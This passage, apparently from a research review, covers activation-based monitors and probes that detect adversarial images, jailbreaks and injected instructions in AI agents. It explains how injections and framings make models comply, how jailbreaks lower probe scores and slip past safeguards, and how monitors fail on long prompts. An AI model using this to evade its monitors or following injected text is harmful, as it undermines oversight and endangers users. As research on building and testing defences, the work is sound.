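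Trying several activation-based detectors adds less evidence than one might expect, because their results can be closely correlated. Across tasks and layers on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with a nearest-neighbour detector's, but at only 0.60 with that of a detector that estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer.

This experiment included no adversarial examples, so it cannot show whether the best detectors of attacks are also the best at this task. EleutherAI's image experiment used different networks. There, a Mahalanobis detector caught attacks on a standard classifier but not on a robust one. A direct test would run the same detectors on both problems in one network and compare their rankings. I don't expect close agreement, since success on population questions did not even carry over from Mistral to Llama.

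### Neuron coverage

Research on software testing provides actual correlations between activations and attacks, although for whole test sets instead of single inputs. Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, and *neuron coverage* applies the same idea to networks. For a test set $T$, a network with neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\big|}{|N|},$$

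where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. If 60 of 100 neurons exceed the threshold on at least one test image, coverage is 60%. The hope was that tests with high coverage would reveal more faults and help developers build more robust networks.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined 100 networks, 75 of which they had retrained with adversarial examples. They compared each network's coverage on the original test images with an estimate of the smallest change that would fool it. The Kendall correlations were between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, a correlation of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage is more robust in about 35% of pairs. The association is weak, and differences in architecture might explain it. Retraining on attacked images that raised coverage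 did not reliably improve robustness.

Earlier studies had found that adding adversarial images to a test set raised its coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed that this could be due to the larger size of the set alone. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured coverage by dividing each neuron's normal range into 1,000 sections and counting how many the test set reached. Adding 5,000 adversarial images made with the CW attack raised coverage from 58.5% to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.5%.

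They then fixed the test set size at 1,000 inputs and built 500 sets for each attack, each with a random share of adversarial inputs, plus 500 sets with only ordinary inputs. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, for two measures. Boundary coverage counts how often neuron activations fall outside their training range, much as a box monitor does for a single input. Surprise coverage measures how widely a test set's kernel density scores, which are computed from activations, are spread.

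| Network and dataset | Measure | Share of FGSM images | Share of CW images | Share of errors in ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Boundary | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Surprise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Surprise | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Boundary | −0.04 | −0.34 | 0.01 |
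| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Surprise | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

Surprise coverage tracks attacks very well on MNIST but not at all on ImageNet. It is also very sensitive to the upper limit of its scale. When Chen and colleagues lowered that limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, both ResNet-20 correlations changed from about 0.7 to −0.86.

In a smaller experiment, they tested Sign-Sign Coverage, which tracks how a change of sign in one neuron affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, its Spearman correlation with the share of CW images was −0.54. Sets with more CW images therefore tended to have lower coverage, whereas users of the measure would hope for higher coverage. The correlation is far too strong to be sampling error, but it comes from one network and one attack.

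For ordinary errors, no measure had even a moderate correlation on any of the nine combinations of network and dataset. But the share of ordinary errors hardly varied from set to set, while the share of attacks ranged from almost none to almost all. LeNet-5 gets 1.3% of MNIST digits wrong, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take four. Such a narrow range would hide most real relationships, so the results don't show that ordinary errors, unlike attacks, leave no trace in the activations. Chen and colleagues also attribute the lack of correlation to the small number of ordinary errors. Sets built to contain anywhere from 0% to 100% ordinary errors would be a better test.

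Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that natural errors differ from those made by attacks. Coverage measures divide the space of possible activations into many small regions. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while the available natural images were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples can therefore find errors almost anywhere, whether or not it increases coverage. They argue that this search probably explains the apparent success of high-coverage testing. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) report in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* that Li and colleagues also found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs.

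Pavlitskaya and colleagues took a network that finds people in crowded scenes and retrained it on images that had caused errors after natural changes or attacks. Retraining helped, but selecting only images that also increased coverage brought no further benefit. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that better coverage measures would solve the problem. A test set that activates everything the network learned in training may share the training set's biases.

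### Monitors tested on several kinds of failure

A more direct approach is to run one monitor on both attacks and natural failures, as *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) did with a hardware monitor for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The monitor checks eight numbers against their normal ranges for the predicted class: two from the input image, three from the activations and three from the output. With the false alarm rate held low, it could not reliably detect single unfamiliar inputs or successful FGSM and PGD attacks, even though none of the attacks was designed to evade it. Severe contrast changes mainly affected the spread of pixel values, which the monitor measures from the input image, so flags on such images would depend little on activations.

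The same monitor reliably detected damage to the network's stored weights when the damage reduced accuracy. This damage persists, so the monitor can combine its flags over many inputs. If a fault raised the flag rate from 1% to 20%, for example, 20 inputs would produce about four flags on average instead of 0.2. An adversarial image has to be detected from a single input. The monitor's attack results alone would therefore have been a poor guide to its usefulness for detecting hardware faults.

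Ordinary mistakes are especially difficult for monitors that detect unfamiliar activations, because a network may classify a cat as a dog when the cat's activations look like those of a normal dog. Hashemi and colleagues tested monitors set to flag about 10% of correctly classified images. On CIFAR-10, a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 24% of the network's ordinary mistakes. It also flagged 57% of traffic signs and 12% of texture images, both of which were unfamiliar to the network. One simpler monitor flagged only 5% of the mistakes, about half its rate for correct answers. On a network trained to recognise traffic signs, three monitors flagged between 22% and 50% of ordinary mistakes. These monitors did better than chance on many failures that weren't caused by attacks, but they missed most of the ordinary mistakes.

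Training on attacks and natural errors together might help, but the evidence is thin. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a detector on ordinary mistakes, then added shifted images and finally FGSM and PGD attacks. Its AUROC on ordinary CIFAR-10 mistakes was 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so the average of 0.79 describes none of them well. Both the training and the test mistakes came from the validation set, so the detector may have trained on some of the test images. Every run included attacks in training, so the results can't show whether the attacks helped. In the same test, a Mahalanobis detector scored 0.33, meaning it usually rated mistakes as more normal than correct answers.

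Some designs treat attacks and ordinary errors as separate problems. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) proposes comparing a summary of each image's internal features with one typical of attacked images, and separately with one typical of ordinary errors. Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate sixteen monitoring methods, and only one covers all three of attacks, unfamiliar inputs and ordinary errors. It runs several monitors and combines their results with another model.

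## Probes on language models tested with jailbreaks and injected instructions

Activation-based detectors for language models are mostly probes, and researchers test them on two main kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse to give. An *injected instruction* is text that an attacker plants in an email, web page or file in the hope that someone else's AI agent will read and follow it. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes across many of its products, and Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

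### What counts as an attack on a language model

Unlike small changes to an image, changes to a prompt have no agreed measure of size. Two prompts can ask for the same thing in almost entirely different words, and adding "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning. Tramèr's check at half the size limit therefore does not apply.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, divide a jailbreak into a goal, which is what the attacker wants, and a framing, which is how the prompt presents it. Attackers can keep the goal and vary the framing without following any fixed pattern. In the paper's simple model of why this works, the language model complies if

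$$\omega(F)^\top (r - b) > U,$$

where $r$ and $b$ are the rewards and penalties of carrying out the task, $U$ is a threshold, and the framing $F$ determines the weights $\omega(F)$. Suppose that $r - b$ is 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harm, and that $U$ is 0. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is −0.5 and the model refuses. A framing that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the total to 1.0, and the model complies with the same task. The formula is an assumption borrowed from research on human attitudes, but it shows why a detector of harmful goals and a detector of suspicious framings could disagree.

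Tests can also differ in what their labels mean. A plain request for help with a cyberattack is harmful but not disguised. An instruction to pay a stranger, hidden in a bill, is an attack even if the agent ignores it, though the same words would be harmless if they came from the user. Kale and Vishwanath therefore define an injection by whether the planted text tries to divert the agent from its user's request. A probe might detect harm, attacks or obedience, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

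### How probes passed an injection test on position and length

In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath published a detailed study of how much these labels can hide. They ran six open models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking service. They recorded the model's activations just before each action and trained a linear probe on each layer. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights.

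In the usual test, the probe should flag the moments when the agent has just read planted text. The other moments in the same attacked runs are the harmless inputs. The standard probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on this test.

Kale and Vishwanath then trained a classifier on only seven numbers, with no access to the model. Four of the numbers described the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three gave lengths of text. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so a classifier can detect them from position and length alone. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 on this test may therefore be detecting the injection, or only features typical of a certain step in a certain kind of conversation.

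To separate these possibilities, they compared each attack with other versions of the same moment:

- The *clean twin* is the same moment of the same task in a run without any injection.
- The *look-alike* keeps the formatting of the injection, including its claim to be an important message from the user, but contains only a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday.
- The *harmless instruction* puts an ordinary request meant for a person in place of the injection, for example a reminder to take a laptop to a workshop.
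- The *plain-text attack* keeps the attacker's request but removes the formatting, so the probe should still flag it.

The clean twin corresponds to the unaltered original in image tests, and the look-alike serves much the same purpose as random noise of the same size. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins. The standard probes still had a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they picked up part of the injection. But at the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5, they also flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. They flagged 98% of the plain-text attacks and 90% of the harmless instructions, so a flag on an unformatted instruction was weak evidence that it was hostile.

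### Training on matched harmless cases

To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added clean runs and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, and plain-text attacks as hostile ones, so position and formatting alone no longer predict the label. The table shows the median share of inputs flagged at the default threshold across the six models.

| Input | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
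|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The matched probe also uses a slightly different classifier, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms. That classifier, when trained on the standard data, still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

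Each addition mainly reduced one kind of false alarm. In a separate comparison with the layer held fixed, adding clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding look-alikes alone cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations cut false alarms on twins only to 45%. Extra harmless data is therefore much less useful if it doesn't match the attacks in the relevant respect.

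The repair also worked less well outside the format used in training. In familiar applications, the matched probe flagged 49% of harmless notices put into two other attack formats, compared with 11% in the training format.

In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied by model. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on clean twins, matched training raised that share from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two probes caught only 23% and 31% of attacks.

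The standard probe also looks much better at a stricter threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of a new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught a median of 87% of the attacks that the agent obeyed, compared with 74% for the matched probe. A threshold this strict is above the scores of most clean twins but below those of most successful attacks. A probe that relies partly on position and formatting can therefore still be useful if the operator can set the threshold on the application's own traffic.

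A filter based on word counts, with no access to activations, separated attacks from their clean counterparts about as well as the matched probe or better. Much of what the probe detects in this benchmark is therefore available in the text. The filter did worse in new applications. With a threshold carried over from the old ones, it caught 38% of the attacks that the agent obeyed, while the matched probe caught 82%. At the default threshold, the filter flagged none of the plain-text attacks in the new applications.

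### Shortcuts in collections of prompts

A probe can also do well on jailbreaks and harmful requests by recognising the datasets, if all the attacks in a test come from some datasets and all the harmless prompts from others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested this with probes on four models and 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, which trains on part of every dataset and tests on the rest, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher than a test on datasets the probe had never seen. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset reached 96.6%, and between 28% and 44% of the probes' most important features depended on the dataset.

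In September 2025, Wang, Wei and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *False Sense of Security* by examining the wording of the prompts. Simple methods that count short sequences of words detected malicious inputs about as well as probes did. In controlled experiments, including some with the harmful meaning removed, the probes relied on instruction patterns and trigger words. These studies show that high scores on familiar datasets are weak evidence that a probe uses information about harm, though the activations may still contain it.

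### Why a harm detector can correlate negatively with attacks

A probe that detects harm fairly well can still be worse than useless as a detector of attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, including two linear probes trained to separate harmful from harmless requests. They set each probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. The main tests used Vicuna-7B, a weakly safety-trained model from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

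| Test | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests from one benchmark | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Plain harmful requests flagged | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Attacked prompts flagged | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Harmless benchmark requests flagged | 26% | 7% |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topic or style. The middle-layer probe did respond to harm, but its threshold, which was meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble the harmful requests.

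The attacked prompts had the same harmful goals as the plain ones, yet the middle-layer probe scored them 66.4 points lower on average. The highest score of any attacked prompt was −10.5, and the threshold was −5.2. With these flag rates and equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the phi coefficient for the same probe at the same threshold would be:

| Prompts to flag | Prompts to pass | Phi |
|---|---|---|
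| Plain harmful | Harmless | 0.64 |
| Attacked harmful | Harmless | −0.39 |
| Attacked harmful | Plain harmful | −0.90 |

The negative phi probably arises because the probe and the model's refusals depend on related information. The probe measures how harmful a request looks in the model's activations. A jailbreak can stop the model from refusing by making the request look harmless in those activations, and an attack that succeeds this way also lowers the probe's score. The probe could therefore still be a good harm detector on plain requests.

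The attack also took the probe into account, which helps explain why the probe flagged none of the 300 prompts. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the probe 700 prompts from attacks on the unprotected model or on one of the other safeguards, it flagged only 30.

Jailbreaks can make harmful requests harder or easier to detect, depending on the probe. In Google's January 2026 study of Gemini, Kramár and colleagues applied published jailbreaks to a set of harmful cyber requests. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of the plain requests and 70% of the jailbroken ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token (a word or word fragment), missed 10% of the plain requests and only 2% of the jailbroken ones.

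A detector could look for signs of disguise instead of signs of harm. Farzam and colleagues split a model's activations into parts that describe the prompt's goal and its framing, and flag prompts with unusual framings. This approach should flag disguised attacks more reliably, but it would probably miss harmful requests made openly. They also found that goal and framing information are concentrated at different layers, which could affect what a probe on any single layer detects.

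Agreement with attacks can also overstate how much protection a probe gives. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the middle-layer probe flagged 48 of 100 attacked prompts. In all 48 cases, the attack had failed to find a prompt that got past the probe. Without the probe, the model gave a harmful answer to only one of those requests. In a larger test on that model, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attacked prompts, but most of these attacks would have failed anyway. Which prompts led to harm hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.965 between the outcomes with and without the probe.

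### Whether a monitor needs the original computation

One reason to read activations is that they might reveal how the model came to obey an attacker, which the text may not show. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026). They gave models questions with two possible answers and added something that favoured one answer. In one task this was a hint from the user, and in the other it was an instruction, injected into a proposed code change, telling the agent to accept the change. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the addition. This label is much closer to obedience than one that only records whether the model read planted text.

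The monitors were more flexible than ordinary probes. Each was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the conversation had ended and could use the model's stored activations from the whole of it. Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the activations from the original run. They trained others on activations from the same model after changing the conversation in one of three ways:

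- They paraphrased the input.
- They kept the exact text but put the whole conversation into a single user message.
- They kept the text and the chat format but added a system prompt saying that the conversation was a replay.

All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. On the task with user hints, the monitor using the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. The monitors that read the exact text in a changed format or with the added system prompt reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those that read paraphrases reached 0.87 to 0.91. On both tasks, the original activations added at most 0.014 to the AUROC of the best alternative.

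Most of the monitor's success therefore did not require the particular computation that produced the answer, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor detects the internal process behind the model's decision. These results do not show that a monitor without any activations would do as well, because all the alternatives used the same model's activations on similar or identical text.

The original activations often had a larger advantage over the alternatives in a smaller group of difficult cases, where paraphrasing the question changed whether the addition had made a difference. A simple baseline that used only how strongly the model preferred its answer did well overall, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower in these cases than in the rest. An average over all cases can therefore hide where access to the original activations is most useful.

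### Attack methods missing from the calibration data

The attacks that a probe faces in use may come from methods that did not exist when its developers trained it. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a monitor that tries to detect the arrival of a new method. It measures how far each prompt's activations lie from those of every known method, using a Mahalanobis distance. If $R_{k,i}$ are the distances of $n_k$ sample prompts from method $k$, and $S_k(x)$ is the distance of the new prompt, then

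$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}.$$

If four of 99 sample prompts lie at least as far from the centre of method $k$ as the new prompt does, $p_k$ is 0.05. The monitor averages $-\ln p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. A switch from one known method to another should rarely cause an alarm, because the recent prompts still fit at least one known method.

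Qian and colleagues tested eleven jailbreak methods on four models, each time leaving one method out of the known set. With thresholds that kept false alarms rare, the monitor detected the omitted method in 46% of streams. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%.

Detection depended strongly on how similar the new method was to known ones. Over the eleven methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the distance to the closest known method was 0.98. The paper also proves that the ten-prompt monitor's detection probability is at least

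$$1 - 3K \exp\left(-\frac{20\,\Delta^2}{b^2}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of known methods, $\Delta$ is how far the average evidence exceeds the threshold for the closest known method, and $b$ is the largest value that $-\ln p_k$ can take. The formula applies only when $\Delta$ is positive. With ten known methods and 99 sample prompts for each, it guarantees 95% detection only if $\Delta$ is at least 2.6. The new prompts would need typical values of $p_k$ below about 0.03 for every known method, when the smallest possible value is 0.01. The guarantee is therefore useful only for methods that look very different from all the known ones.

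Two existing filters blocked only 40% and 30% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded in the test streams, so a new method may still be a problem even if it resembles a known one. Adding either version of the monitor raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming that sending a prompt for stricter review always prevents harm. The streams contained only attack prompts, so the results don't show how often the monitor would disrupt ordinary users.

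### Changes in ordinary and hostile traffic

A probe that detects published jailbreaks well can still fail on longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of traffic. Some of the long test prompts had a harmful request hidden among whole collections of code. The table shows the share of attacks missed, with false alarms in the last column.

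| Probe | Short plain attacks | Published jailbreaks | Long attacks | Attacks that build up over several turns | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 14% | 70% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 2% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9% | 3% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 9% | 2% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |

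The attention probe caught 98% of published jailbreaks but missed 88% of long attacks, although length was the main difference between them. Testing it only on known jailbreaks would have been very misleading about its performance on long prompts.

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens with a score of 5 each, and the prompt has 899,900 other tokens with a score of −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. A probe that combined several such maxima missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

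For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It handles long prompts about as well as a probe trained on them, without the 22-fold increase in training cost. But it missed 42% of harmful requests that another AI model had rewritten as part of a story. The researchers conclude that good results on varied traffic require both a suitable design and varied training data, and that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

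*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe trained on much more varied data: about a million labelled passages from long agent sessions, some simulated and some from real use. The probe, built for Reflection AI's Beam model, updates its score at every token and keeps a memory of the earlier conversation. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of sessions with no harmful content.

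Those figures probably overstate the probe's accuracy across all passages. An AI judge labeled the passages, and the researchers left out those where its answers could lead to different conclusions. The probe also performed worse on sessions from real use than on simulated ones at the same thresholds, so testing it only on simulated attacks would have produced better results.

The false alarm rate also varied with the type of traffic, so a single rate cannot describe a probe for every use. At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless single requests about cybersecurity. It detected 78.7% of harmful single requests, well below its rate on passages from long sessions. When few false alarms were allowed, general-purpose AI models reading the text did better than the probe on these single requests.

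Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts had succeeded, and only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. The probe reduced the number of harmful tasks with at least one successful attack from 77 to 16, out of 88. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so these attacks were not adapted to it. Attackers or models optimised against a probe can defeat it.
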